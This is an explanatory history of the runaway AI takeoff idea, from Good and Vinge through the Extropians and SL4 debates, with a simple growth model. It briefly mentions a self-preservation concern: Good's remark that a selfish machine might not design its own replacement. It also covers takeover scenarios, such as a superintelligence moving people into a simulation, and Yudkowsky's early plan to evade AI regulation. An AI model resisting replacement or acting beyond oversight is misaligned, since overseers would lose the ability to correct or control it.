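# Runaway AI takeoff as a rationalist concern, from the Shock Level 4 mailing list to the AI safety movement

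## What is a runaway AI takeoff?

A runaway AI takeoff is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the ability of AI systems, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. People who worry about it think machines could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, perhaps too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake. The idea dates from the first decades of electronic computing. Around 2000, a small group of futurists began arguing about it on internet mailing lists, mainly Shock Level 4 (SL4). It then became the founding worry of the rationalists, a community that formed around two blogs later in the 2000s, and of much of the AI safety field.

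### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form and the name "intelligence explosion". His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though most later writers date it to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

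Gizmodo noted that discussions of AI and the Singularity rarely leave this argument out. In the paper's first sentence, Good claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The first inference is close to true by definition, because a machine that beats every human at every intellectual task also beats every human at designing machines. The argument depends mostly on a step that Good left implicit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that the process has to repeat, with the second machine designing a third, the third a fourth, and so on. But repetition alone doesn't produce an explosion. If the second machine is 50 per cent better than the first, the third is 25 per cent better than the second, and the gain keeps halving, then every machine designs a better one, but none ever exceeds about 2.4 times the ability of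 the first.

So the argument needs a further premise, that large improvements remain achievable as the machines get better. The philosopher David Chalmers made part of this explicit by requiring an "extendible" method of building AI, meaning one that yields more intelligent systems when someone improves it. The improvements needn't go on without limit, though. According to Muehlhauser (2012), an explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. At the time, he ran the Singularity Institute, the non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had founded to build self-improving AI.

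Good (1962) had already considered some of these gaps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He accepted that machine intelligence might have an upper limit, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. He also saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He used "explosive" to mean only far faster than anything that had yet happened in any science.

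That leaves open how abrupt the change would be, which Good addressed most clearly in an earlier lecture at IBM. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came close to some critical size. If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He thought the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. The critical size was a conjecture about how intelligence works, and someone could accept either it or the argument about machines designing machines without accepting the other.

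### Three meanings of "Singularity"

The intelligence explosion is often called the Singularity, which has caused much confusion. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge did the most to popularize the term. His web page *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first use of the idea in print to an opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Vinge (1993) gave a fuller statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an address to a NASA-sponsored symposium.

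Vinge told his audience that the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence would soon cause a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He saw four ways such entities might arise. Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer; a large network might "wake up" together with its users; a person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three depended on better hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady pace. Largely because of that steady improvement, Vinge expected greater than human intelligence within thirty years, by 2023.

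The word "singularity" had an older use. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge quotes a recollection of the mathematician John von Neumann talking about technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb.

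By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" for at least three different claims. In a 2007 blog post for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky sorted these claims into schools and gave the first school a modest "core" version and a bolder "strong" version.

- Accelerating change is the claim that technology feeds on itself and therefore speeds up, while human intuition expects the future to bring about as much change as the past did. In the strong version progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so that a forecaster can put dates on it. The encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the rationalists' main website, attaches this school to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who dates the Singularity to 2045.
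- The event horizon is a claim about prediction, and the entry attaches it to Vinge. Human minds have produced all progress so far. To predict an agent one must be at least as smart as it is, so once smarter agents exist, people can no longer foresee where technology will go.
- The intelligence explosion is Good's claim, a feedback loop in which an intelligence makes itself smarter and thereby gets better at making itself smarter. On the strong version the loop produces a dramatic leap very quickly. It need not run on computers alone, since people with augmented or genetically altered brains might start one too.

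Any one of these claims can be true without the others. Computer chips could keep improving exponentially for decades with human engineers doing all the work, which would be acceleration without an intelligence explosion. And if nobody can predict what happens after smarter minds arrive, then extending a smooth curve through that point is worthless as a forecast, and so is any confident claim that the outcome will be bad. Someone who fears a runaway takeoff therefore needs the third claim, the intelligence explosion, and can't hold the strong form of the second without giving up much of the warning.

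### Hard and soft takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A soft takeoff takes years or decades and spreads across many projects, while a hard takeoff takes minutes to months, and writers usually imagine it happening inside one project. The informal word for a hard takeoff by a single AI system is "foom", familiar from a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson.

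LessWrong's entry on takeoff lists reasons for expecting a soft or a hard takeoff. It would be soft if the learning algorithms needed more than the available hardware could provide, or if the AI had to learn from events in the outside world, which happen at their own pace. Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a hard takeoff include a resource overhang, meaning existing computing power that an AI could use as soon as it knew how. He also pointed to the small genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans, which came with an enormous difference in ability.

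His early picture of a hard takeoff started from a seed AI, his term for an AI built to understand and rewrite its own design. This would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next easier or faster. Ord uses the phrase more loosely. He includes an AI that builds an entirely new system as well as one that edits its own files, and he includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work. He also allows that the gains might quickly fizzle out. So recursive self-improvement doesn't have to be fast, and a fast takeoff could happen without it, since human engineers might stumble on a large advance by themselves.

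People who argue about takeoff often conflate three questions: when human-level AI will arrive, how fast it will improve after that, and whether one project will pull ahead of the rest.

Good's predictions show why the date should be treated separately. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 his guess was 1978. In his paper on ultraintelligent machines, he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. None of this happened on time, but the design argument is unaffected because it contains no dates. The Singularity Institute later treated the date separately too, saying that it did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would come and that its interest was in making the consequences good. A person can coherently expect human-level AI in fifty years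 and superintelligence a week later, or human-level AI next year followed by decades of slow gains.

Whether one project pulls ahead depends partly on speed. If two projects are a month apart on the same path and ability doubles every year, the leader is about 6 per cent more able than its rival. If ability doubles every week, the leader is about twenty times as able. This assumes that the follower can't copy, buy or steal what the leader has found, and that the leader doesn't share it. In 1962 Good imagined a friendlier case, in which the first two machines, one American and one Russian, decide to join into a single machine. Yudkowsky's later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his attempt to treat the subject in economic terms, has a section on local and distributed explosions.

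### The simplest model

A single equation captures much of the disagreement about speed. Let I stand for the ability of AI systems, starting at 1, and suppose that

dI/dt = I^k

The left side is the rate at which ability grows. The exponent k stands for how strongly ability feeds back into progress. At k = 0 there is no feedback and ability grows at a constant rate. At k = 1, doubling the ability of AI doubles the speed of progress, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Above 1, doubling ability more than doubles the speed. Between 0 and 1 better AI still helps, but each doubling of ability buys less than a doubling of speed, as one would expect if new ideas become harder to find. (Ord writes the exponent as r, a letter that other researchers use for the returns to research, the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.)

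For k other than 1, the time to reach a level I is (I^(1−k) − 1)/(1 − k). For k = 1 it is the natural logarithm of I. A thousandfold rise then takes the following times:

| k | From 1 to 10 | From 10 to 100 | From 100 to 1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90 | 900 | 999 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 13.7 | 43.2 | 61.2 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.999 |

One unit is the time that ability would take to double if it kept growing at its starting pace. If that unit is a year, the thousandfold rise takes six decades with k = 0.5, about seven years with k = 1, and just under one year with k = 2. With k = 2, the first tenfold gain takes almost eleven months and the final one about three days. Early on, the three curves would be hard to tell apart with rough measurements. After six months, ability is about 1.6 for k = 0.5, about 1.65 for k = 1 and 2 for k = 2.

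With k = 2 the equation also gives infinite ability at the end of the first year. Mathematicians call this a singularity, in a stricter sense than Vinge's. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen. The usual view is that growth might follow such a curve, perhaps across a very large range of ability, before reaching some limit.

Growth is more limited when improvements come in steps. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. If k is still 2, but each round of improvement takes a full unit of time and adds the square of current ability, then ability runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. Passing a thousand takes four units instead of one. Growth is still very fast, but ability never becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord proves that this could happen only if the generation time shrank towards zero quickly enough, which he thinks is very unlikely.

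How short the loop can get depends on what the AI is improving. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates improvements to software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only requires developers to train new models, while the chip production loop has the longest because it requires building factories.

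The model assumes a value for k and cannot establish it. It produces an explosion if k is 2 and a long climb if k is 0.5. k combines how much a smarter AI speeds up research, how quickly the easy discoveries run out, and how long the work has to wait for experiments and hardware. Those are empirical matters, and k can change from one level of ability to the next. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, though he still counts them as some evidence.

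The variable I is also a problem, because intelligence has no agreed unit. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially. Measuring the logarithm of ability instead of ability itself turns exponential growth into linear growth, so k drops from 1 to 0 even though only the scale has changed.

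The value k = 1 also doesn't separate safe progress from dangerous progress. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, which Ord thinks could itself be dangerous.

### Who the rationalists are

The rationalists are a loose community of people who try to reason better and act on the results, drawing on probability theory and psychological research on systematic errors of judgement. They overlap heavily with transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Many rationalists regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

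The argument about takeoff is older than the rationalist community. Its earliest venue was the Extropians list, a mailing list for an optimistic branch of transhumanism. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed Vinge's Singularity there for about two weeks in September 1998; Yudkowsky took part and Vinge replied. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message on SL4 to 6 February 2000, a few months before the Singularity Institute was founded that July. Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky launched LessWrong in February 2009 with his Overcoming Bias posts as its first material. Hal Finney, Hanson and Yudkowsky all posted in the 1998 discussion and appear on an early list of contributors to Overcoming Bias.

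## What did futurists make of the idea before the Shock Level 4 list?

In the 1990s futurists argued about a runaway takeoff mainly on the Extropians mailing list, and they generally liked the prospect. The list grew out of the magazine *Extropy*, which two graduate students, Max More and T. O. Morrow, had launched in 1988 with a first issue of 50 copies. *The Extropian Creed*, an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, dates the list to 1991.

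"Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, used it for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. The Observer (1995) found a loose group of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians who dismissed talk of finite resources. Their reading list, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, included Eric Drexler's book on nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* and Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. They therefore came to superhuman AI as something to look forward to, like longer lives and settlements in space, and many of them saw government as the most likely obstacle.

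The early years of the argument are hard to recover. In August, More (1996) told a member that there was no archive of the list's first five years and that a web archive had begun only a couple of weeks earlier.

### "As fast as possible"

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 17 when he announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the list in November 1996. In that message, Yudkowsky (1996) said the essay would impress on readers how incomprehensible smarter-than-human minds would be, and how futile it was to discuss life after their arrival. He also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

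Yudkowsky had come across the idea a few months earlier in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled thinking first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his own life.

The essay contained a simple argument for explosive growth, which Hanson later quoted on the list. With human engineers, computer speed doubles about every two years, and on that trend computers match human minds around 2035. Suppose the computers then take over the engineering. Their first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, when computing speed becomes infinite. This is the k = 2 case of the simplest model, because every doubling of speed halves the wait for the next.

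In 1996 Yudkowsky was sure that superhuman minds would be ethical, and he concluded that he would survive and become one. By September 1998 he still expected them to be ethical but thought they might take people apart for spare atoms anyway. He wrote that his dedication would be much the same whether the probabilities in question were 0 or 90 per cent. He argued that some generation would have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, and that it might not be so horrible for humanity to die giving birth to something greater. So he had considered human extinction well before he treated it as a reason for caution.

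Yudkowsky was also in a hurry. In September 1999 another member asked where he got the date 2020. Yudkowsky (1999) replied that AI researchers would need that long if he wasn't running things, and that he would like to have it done by 2005.

### The discussion of September 1998

Hanson tried to get the list to examine one version of the Singularity properly, and chose Vinge's. He later put fifteen of the posts online.

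In a post, Finney (1998), a programmer later known for his early part in Bitcoin, disputed the claim that nobody can foresee what superhuman minds will do. People often said that humans would understand such minds no better than insects understand humans. Finney replied that insects do rather well. A butterfly doesn't understand people, but it avoids large animals, which is useful because some people try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived around humans. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans without following their thoughts. If he was right, it is at least possible to forecast that superhuman minds would be dangerous.

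Hanson was more interested in speed. He read Vinge as claiming that progress gets faster as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He doubted this because progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and because computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney answered that computers might still be too small a share of the world's thinking power to matter, but would dominate it within a few decades. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument. He said that if computing power kept growing at its present rate, the result would be a doubling about every two years, which might not be fast enough for what Vinge had described.

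Finney then suggested that economic growth might be the wrong measure, because laboratories would produce ideas faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice.

Vinge joined Finney and colleagues' discussion on 16 September. He summarized his view in two claims: a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any before. For planning purposes he distinguished a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no Singularity at all, so this vocabulary is older than the SL4 list. He called it foolish to bet on the outcome, but still ranked the possibilities. He put a very hard takeoff first, though he expected it to come from finely distributed computer systems rather than a single program rewriting itself. He ranked second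 the possibility that there would be no Singularity because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of their software. Enhanced human intelligence tied for third with "Metaman", the idea that people and their machines are merging into one global organism, which he thought would probably mean a very gentle takeoff.

Hanson gave up because, as far as he could see, Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhumans, and was unwilling to defend his opinions about how soon or how fast. That seems fair, judging by the posts Hanson kept, since Vinge ranked his scenarios without giving a testable mechanism.

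Hanson called Yudkowsky's doubling argument the closest thing he had seen to a coherent case for explosive growth. It requires that doubling times shorten in proportion to the thinking applied to computer design. Hanson pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930, but doubling times had not shortened to match. He believed they had not tracked the number of hardware designers either, though he had no figures and asked if anyone did. If the industry doubled its research staff next year, he said, nobody would expect the doubling time to halve.

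Damien Sullivan, another member, added that the loop was already running, since engineers use each chip to design a faster one. He could see why this would be exponential but not why it would be explosive.

In his reply, Yudkowsky conceded that the doubling story wasn't plausible as an actual scenario and said he had meant it as an illustration of feedback. But he thought it left out the most important things, which were nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought as opposed to its speed. He argued that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made, and that such positive feedback tends to run to extremes.

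This doesn't answer Hanson, who accepted that there would be feedback but questioned how strong it would be. Yudkowsky also wrote that he believed in the Singularity because he personally thought he could bring it about. With as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he thought he could build an AI of superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

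He knew how this sort of thing looked. The same day, he posted a mock-biblical account of the debate. In it, Drexler sees total control over matter, Hanson sees another economic revolution, Yudkowsky sees intelligence as the source of all power, and each trusts his own field above the others.

### Does human-level AI lead at once to superhuman AI?

Yudkowsky expected the Singularity to come from AI rather than from improved human brains. In a reply to Finney, he argued that brain surgery would need years of lead time and would have to begin in infancy to be really effective, whereas an AI could work on itself directly (Yudkowsky, 1998).

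Finney asked what a self-improving machine would be getting better at, since the improvement would mean nothing if each machine were good only at designing the next. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that a seed AI would redesign itself one module at a time, and that modules have plain measures of performance, such as speed, search depth or the ability to beat the chess computer Deep Blue. Finney also worried that one machine might develop a pointless hobby and pass it on, so that its successors devoted superhuman skill to something like anagrams. Yudkowsky said that the AI would have to leave its goals alone at first, and that once it passed human intelligence, people would have to rely on it not to make such dumb mistakes.

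Finney also suggested that intelligence might be mostly search, and that search problems grow so quickly that ten times the computing power adds only a little more ability. Yudkowsky hoped that quantum computers would get around this, at least in theory, but that was too optimistic as a general answer. For a search with no structure to exploit, a quantum computer reduces a million steps to about a thousand. This helps, but the number of steps needed for an exponential problem still grows exponentially.

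Most people who heard Vinge's argument questioned whether anyone would ever build human-level AI. More had no doubt that someone would, but he did not see why drastically superhuman AI should follow immediately. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection anyone had raised, and he wrote a long technical document on AI design to try to answer it.

Yudkowsky's answer uses three quantities. Power is the computing hardware available to the AI, efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets out of that hardware, and intelligence is the result. Hardware stays roughly fixed in the short run, but a smarter AI can optimize its own code better, which raises efficiency and therefore intelligence again. The AI gets stuck if the gains shrink quickly from one round to the next, but keeps improving if each gain leads to another at least as large. Yudkowsky called the point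 where this sustained improvement begins the Transcend Point.

Yudkowsky expected an AI to get stuck well below human level, at the stage where it can tune its existing parts but cannot understand its own overall design. He took Eurisko as a precedent, since Douglas Lenat's program could revise its own rules of thumb but could not program new domains. Once past this sticking point, he thought, an AI would rise quickly through the human range without stopping. He also thought "human-level" was a misleading label, because an AI with every human ability would also have a computer's speed and accuracy. A Kasparov with these advantages could pause for a fraction of a second and check a million chess moves. Such an AI might also perceive program code as directly as people perceive shapes.

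Yudkowsky then made a stronger case for More's view than More had in the passage he quoted. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mark a bottleneck that any mind would hit. Yudkowsky's own "Algernon's Law" also supported this view, since it held that any simple enhancement of the human mind must carry a net evolutionary cost, or evolution would already have made it. He admitted that these arguments made More's hypothesis begin to sound almost inevitable. But he answered that people don't wire their own brains. Genes and a much simpler process of growth do that, so the human plateau shows little about a mind that can rewrite itself.

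He still thought progress could stall. If human programmers turned out to be more efficient than the process that wires the brain, their AI might reach human ability on a tenth of the brain's computing power. If it then had no spare hardware and couldn't program better than its creators, it could stay at human level for years, through two or three doublings of computer power. He put the upper limit at ten years. The opposite case worried him less, because a clumsy AI that needed a hundred times the brain's power to get going would have a vast surplus once it learned to be efficient.

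Yudkowsky's account depends on how much efficiency a gain in intelligence produces, which he had not measured. He called parts of the account guesses and did not derive the ten-year limit. But allowing for a stall of up to ten years was a large concession, since he had told the list that the final step might take an hour.

### Future Shock Levels

In 1999 Yudkowsky published a scale for sorting people by how much future they could face calmly. It had five main levels:

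- **Level 0** covers the technology of everyday life, and the average person is comfortable with it.
- **Level 1** covers the frontier of current technology, such as virtual reality or living to a hundred. Early adopters and readers of *Wired* belong here.
- **Level 2** covers medical immortality, space exploration and major genetic engineering, the ordinary furniture of science fiction.
- **Level 3** covers nanotechnology, human-equivalent AI and copying a mind into a computer. This was where he placed the Extropians.
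- **Level 4** covers the Singularity and the end of life as people know it.

In a notice about the scale, the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology non-profit, asked readers which level they could face with "calm acceptance". It said that levels below that one should seem boring and levels above it flaky. The institute also recommended the scale as a tool of "memetic engineering", the craft of wording ideas so that they spread, because careful phrasing could move people up a level.

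Readers soon used the levels to describe what fascinates people. In October 2000 a member of the Extropians list remarked that New Agers scored as high as Extropians. Yudkowsky (2000) objected that the scale was about what no longer shocks a person, and he put New Agers at about minus three because pyramids still impressed them. But he acknowledged that nearly everyone now used the levels to describe fascination, and said he should probably revise the page to match.

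The difference affects how a group treats its critics. By Yudkowsky's definition, Hanson could be comfortable at level 4 and still think the argument for explosive growth was poor. If the level measures fascination instead, a sceptic counts as someone at a lower level.

### A programme for bringing it about

By the start of 2000 Yudkowsky was trying to organize the people at the top of the scale. An existing definition made a "Singularitarian" someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, changed it to someone who acts to make the event more likely. (The surviving copy dates from April 2001 and includes later remarks about Friendly AI.)

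He argued for haste because he believed nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a very short war across the whole planet. He expected someone to build either a superweapon or a superintelligence eventually, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He also objected to delay because 150,000 people died every day. He still would not support a ban on nanotechnology, because he thought it would hand the technology to rogue states and terrorists, and that regulators who started with nanotechnology would move on to AI. He also acknowledged the influence of the Extropians and of libertarian science fiction, whose readers felt strongly about any attempt to suppress technology.

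This case needs some reason to think a superintelligence would turn out well, and the one Yudkowsky had given in 1998 was weak. He argued that true beliefs survive better than false ones as a mind grows smarter, and that moral questions are questions of truth, so a superintelligence would drop arbitrary goals in favour of rational ones. He thought there was an 85 per cent chance that this became certain beyond some level of intelligence. He did not know what the rational goals would be, and wrote that "we're dead" if superintelligences needed atoms and saw no value in humans.

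*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out practical steps for building a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He meant the date as a deadline for beating nanotechnology, not a forecast. Volunteers would write an open-source core for AI programs. Companies would adopt it for the mundane purpose of making software cheaper to write and debug, and the resulting industry would improve it at the speed of the early Web. The Singularity Institute would start with one or two full-time developers, seek most of its money from Silicon Valley millionaires, and eventually fund the final project.

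He also planned for resistance. He said supporters should oppose AI regulation and evade it if it passed, and that the project might have to move to Australia or even China. When the time came to run what he called the Last Program, he thought it would help if the suppliers of supercomputers either believed in the project or deliberately ignored it.

Much of this was soon out of date. After the Institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note that an AI industry might be unnecessary. A private research team would design the seed AI, and there was no current plan to develop it as open source. He now thought the job might take fewer resources than he had expected, and he kept the original plan as a fallback.

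## What did the Shock Level 4 list argue about takeoff?

Members of the Shock Level 4 list mostly assumed that superhuman AI was coming. They disagreed about how early an AI would start rewriting itself, how long it would take to surpass human ability, and whether anyone outside the project building it could make it safer. They carefully defined a hard takeoff but did not measure how fast one would be.

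### The list and its members

Yudkowsky started SL4 as an offshoot of the Extropians list, for people who wanted to discuss the top level of his Future Shock scale. Its first message was sent on 6 February 2000. The day before, Julian Assange (2000), who later founded WikiLeaks, had asked the Extropians whether they had a filtered version of their list, without the "area 51 debutantes" and other distractions. Nothing ties his question to the new list, but he was not the only subscriber who wanted a more selective one. In 1999 *LIST: Singularitarians* had announced a list whose organizer approved every subscription. Strangers had to send a sample first post, a reason to admit them, or some other account of themselves.

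SL4 first ran on a service called Onelist, and some of its early messages were mundane. In March 2000, for example, the chief executive of a technology company recommended a telephone answering service that he thought was about as competent as a high-school intern.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list, rather than a "free speech" list, that preferred advanced topics to rehashing the basics. This kept newcomers from restarting old arguments. The drawback was that Hanson's 1998 question about the strength of the feedback was basic, and nobody had answered it.

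Yudkowsky's main opponent in technical arguments was Ben Goertzel, who was building his own AI systems, first Webmind and then Novamente. Other members included the programmer Patrick McCuller, the Australian writer Damien Broderick, and Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Some had been discussing the Singularity for years. When Dan Clemmensen said in January 2002 that he had lost his 1996 paper on the subject, Broderick (2002) posted his copy of it the same day in *Paths to the Singularity*.

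In the memoir *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a former member recalls that AI was the big topic, especially whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. The former member names Hal Finney, Max More, Eric Drexler and Robin Hanson among the well-known people of the time, but isn't sure which of them were on SL4.

According to the memoir, the list began to decline after a couple of years, around the time its members started using live chat, which seems a little early. The first SL4 chat was in February 2002, on a server borrowed from the Extropy Institute, and by the end of that year Yudkowsky was announcing monthly chats on the list's own server. Members were still arguing about takeoff in 2003. In May 2004 the list carried the Singularity Institute's *The SIAI Voice* (2004), a newsletter with items on donors, volunteers and the institute's AI project. By October 2011, when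 *Online Community Aging* (2011) plotted the monthly postings of four declining lists, SL4 still had some discussion, but much less than before, and most of the conversation had moved to the blogs.

### Three stages to a hard takeoff

On 5 August 2001, Yudkowsky explained what he meant by a hard takeoff. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) listed the steps for building a seed AI according to his design document, "General Intelligence and Seed AI".

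The first milestone was to get the parts working separately, and the second was to get them to produce a single "choreographed" thought together. The programmers would choose the thought in advance and debug the system until it appeared, but they could use only general machinery, with no code written specially for the demonstration. After that, the work split into three tracks: forming concepts, combining them into thoughts, and getting one thought to lead to another.

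He illustrated the first track with billiard balls. The programmers would write the concept of three billiard balls by hand and work up to the concept of "number". They would then delete "three" and see whether the AI could form it again in a simple model world where it was obvious and useful. Finally, the AI would have to form "number" itself, which he expected to be extremely difficult. He guessed it could learn tic-tac-toe along the way.

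All this belonged to the first of three stages:

- **Stage I** is the reach for general intelligence. The AI already modifies itself, but without understanding, through rules of thumb that improve other rules of thumb, as in Lenat's Eurisko.
- **Stage II** begins when the AI can use its general intelligence to understand its own design. It stops depending on the programming language its makers used and rewrites itself in machine code, the raw instructions a processor carries out.
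- **Stage III** looks more like teaching than programming. The AI's skills, above all its skill at design, rise to human level, or the project adds hardware, until the Singularity arrives.

Yudkowsky then defined a hard takeoff as self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and does not stop until the AI is well beyond human intelligence. He warned that the term did not mean the moment when an AI starts to modify its own code or finishes stage II, although a takeoff might begin then.

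This definition depends on who improves the AI, and neither of its conditions involves time. An AI that surpassed humanity unaided would count as a hard takeoff even if it took ten years. If human engineers took an AI from human level to far beyond it in a week, that would not count. Most later writers use "hard" to mean fast, so the two meanings differ whenever an AI improves itself slowly or people improve it quickly.

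The second condition is also hard to apply, because an AI might improve by itself for a month and then stall, so an observer can confirm the condition only afterwards. Yet Yudkowsky's safety rule depended on the starting point. He wrote that the programmers should have finished with Friendly AI, his name for AI whose goals stay good for people, by the time a hard takeoff starts. If they had not, they must at least have given the AI a "controlled ascent" goal of holding back its own rise. The basic structure of Friendliness had to be complete earlier, before the AI moved into machine code or became significantly creative in thinking about itself.

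Since nobody could be sure when takeoff would start, Yudkowsky made different assumptions for different purposes. He thought cautious planners should assume that humanlike intelligence would come only in stage III, after a great deal of work. For safety, he thought people should assume that a hard takeoff could begin in stage II or even stage I. He guessed that it would begin between these points, after the AI's thinking had become humanlike in kind but significantly before it equalled a person's.

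He justified the early safety deadline by saying that he couldn't tell which things were necessary for a hard takeoff, though he believed he knew how to build many that would be sufficient. Humans may need some faculty to think, but an AI has other advantages and might manage without it. The absence of that faculty therefore didn't prove that a takeoff could not happen yet.

This reasoning is sound within its limits, and it doesn't require a takeoff to be likely at any given stage. It is strongest if early safety measures take little work, and Yudkowsky thought they did. In February 2002 he guessed that the work of building a seed AI would be 80 per cent general intelligence, 10 per cent self-improvement and 10 per cent Friendliness. He also thought programmers could put most of the technical structure from his 2001 book-length design, *Creating Friendly AI*, into a fairly early system, though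 the structure wouldn't have much real content yet. These were guesses about a machine that existed only on paper, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that they had finished the safety design for a mind before seeing how that mind worked.

### How fast would the AI climb?

Yudkowsky was less careful about speed. In May 2001 he described a fast path and a slow path to the Extropians list. On the fast path, an AI reaches some threshold and "flashes off to superintelligence in relatively short order". On the slow path, people build an AI equal to a human and it stays at about that level for fifty years. He called the slow path silly, by which he meant "screamingly anthropomorphic", the sort of thing seen in *Star Wars*.

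A fifty-year standstill looks unlikely, but someone who rejects it can still expect AI to improve steadily over twenty years, a case his two paths leave out. In 1998 he had himself allowed for a stall of up to ten years.

Spike Jones, another Extropian, was bothered by Yudkowsky's remark about people "in denial" of the hard takeoff model. Jones (2001), in *how shall the singularity take off?*, agreed that a hard takeoff was perhaps the best-known model, but wanted to compare it with others and, if possible, write equations for them. He warned that such an equation might contain unknown terms, because they had always been zero at the growth rates seen so far. His example was an AI that tried to stop AI progress, as some humans try to stop the progress of knowledge. The result might be a soft takeoff, or several failed starts before the real takeoff.

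By April 2002 Jones had an extreme picture of a hard takeoff, and he asked the enthusiasts whether it was right. In the last few minutes before the Singularity, the AI would write all the remaining software without human guidance, then move every thinking creature into a simulation so smoothly that none of them noticed. Yudkowsky did not object to "the last few minutes". He replied that any superintelligence worthy of the name could do what Jones described, but that moving people against their will would violate Friendliness.

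In a more useful exchange in February 2002, Goertzel distinguished three depths of self-modification. A human brain learns new ways to learn and to represent knowledge, but its basic mechanisms stay fixed. A more flexible brain could add new chemical messengers or change how its neurons conduct signals. The most flexible brain could rebuild itself molecule by molecule, replacing its neurons with something else.

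Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing weak from strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, an outside process that is already powerful makes the improvements without becoming more powerful itself. Human culture is one example, because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge but leaves the brain as it was. Human evolution is another, because genetic complexity built up and apparently made further complexity easier, but natural selection itself did not change. In strong self-improvement, such as a mind rewriting itself, the process that makes the improvements also improves.

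Both weak processes grew roughly exponentially, but Yudkowsky warned against treating that rate as a minimum for the strong kind. He said a self-enhancing mind might grow more slowly than exponentially in its early stages and faster than exponentially in its later ones. In the equation dI/dt = I^k, k could start below 1 and later rise above it.

This was more modest than his position of 1998, when he had told Hanson that such feedback tends to run to extremes. It also weakens the historical evidence on Hanson's side, since the growth of the world's population shows little about minds that redesign themselves. But history can't support the prediction of an explosion either, and the list had no other data. Goertzel said someone could work out the mathematics of the different kinds of self-modification, but he wouldn't do it that day and might the next month.

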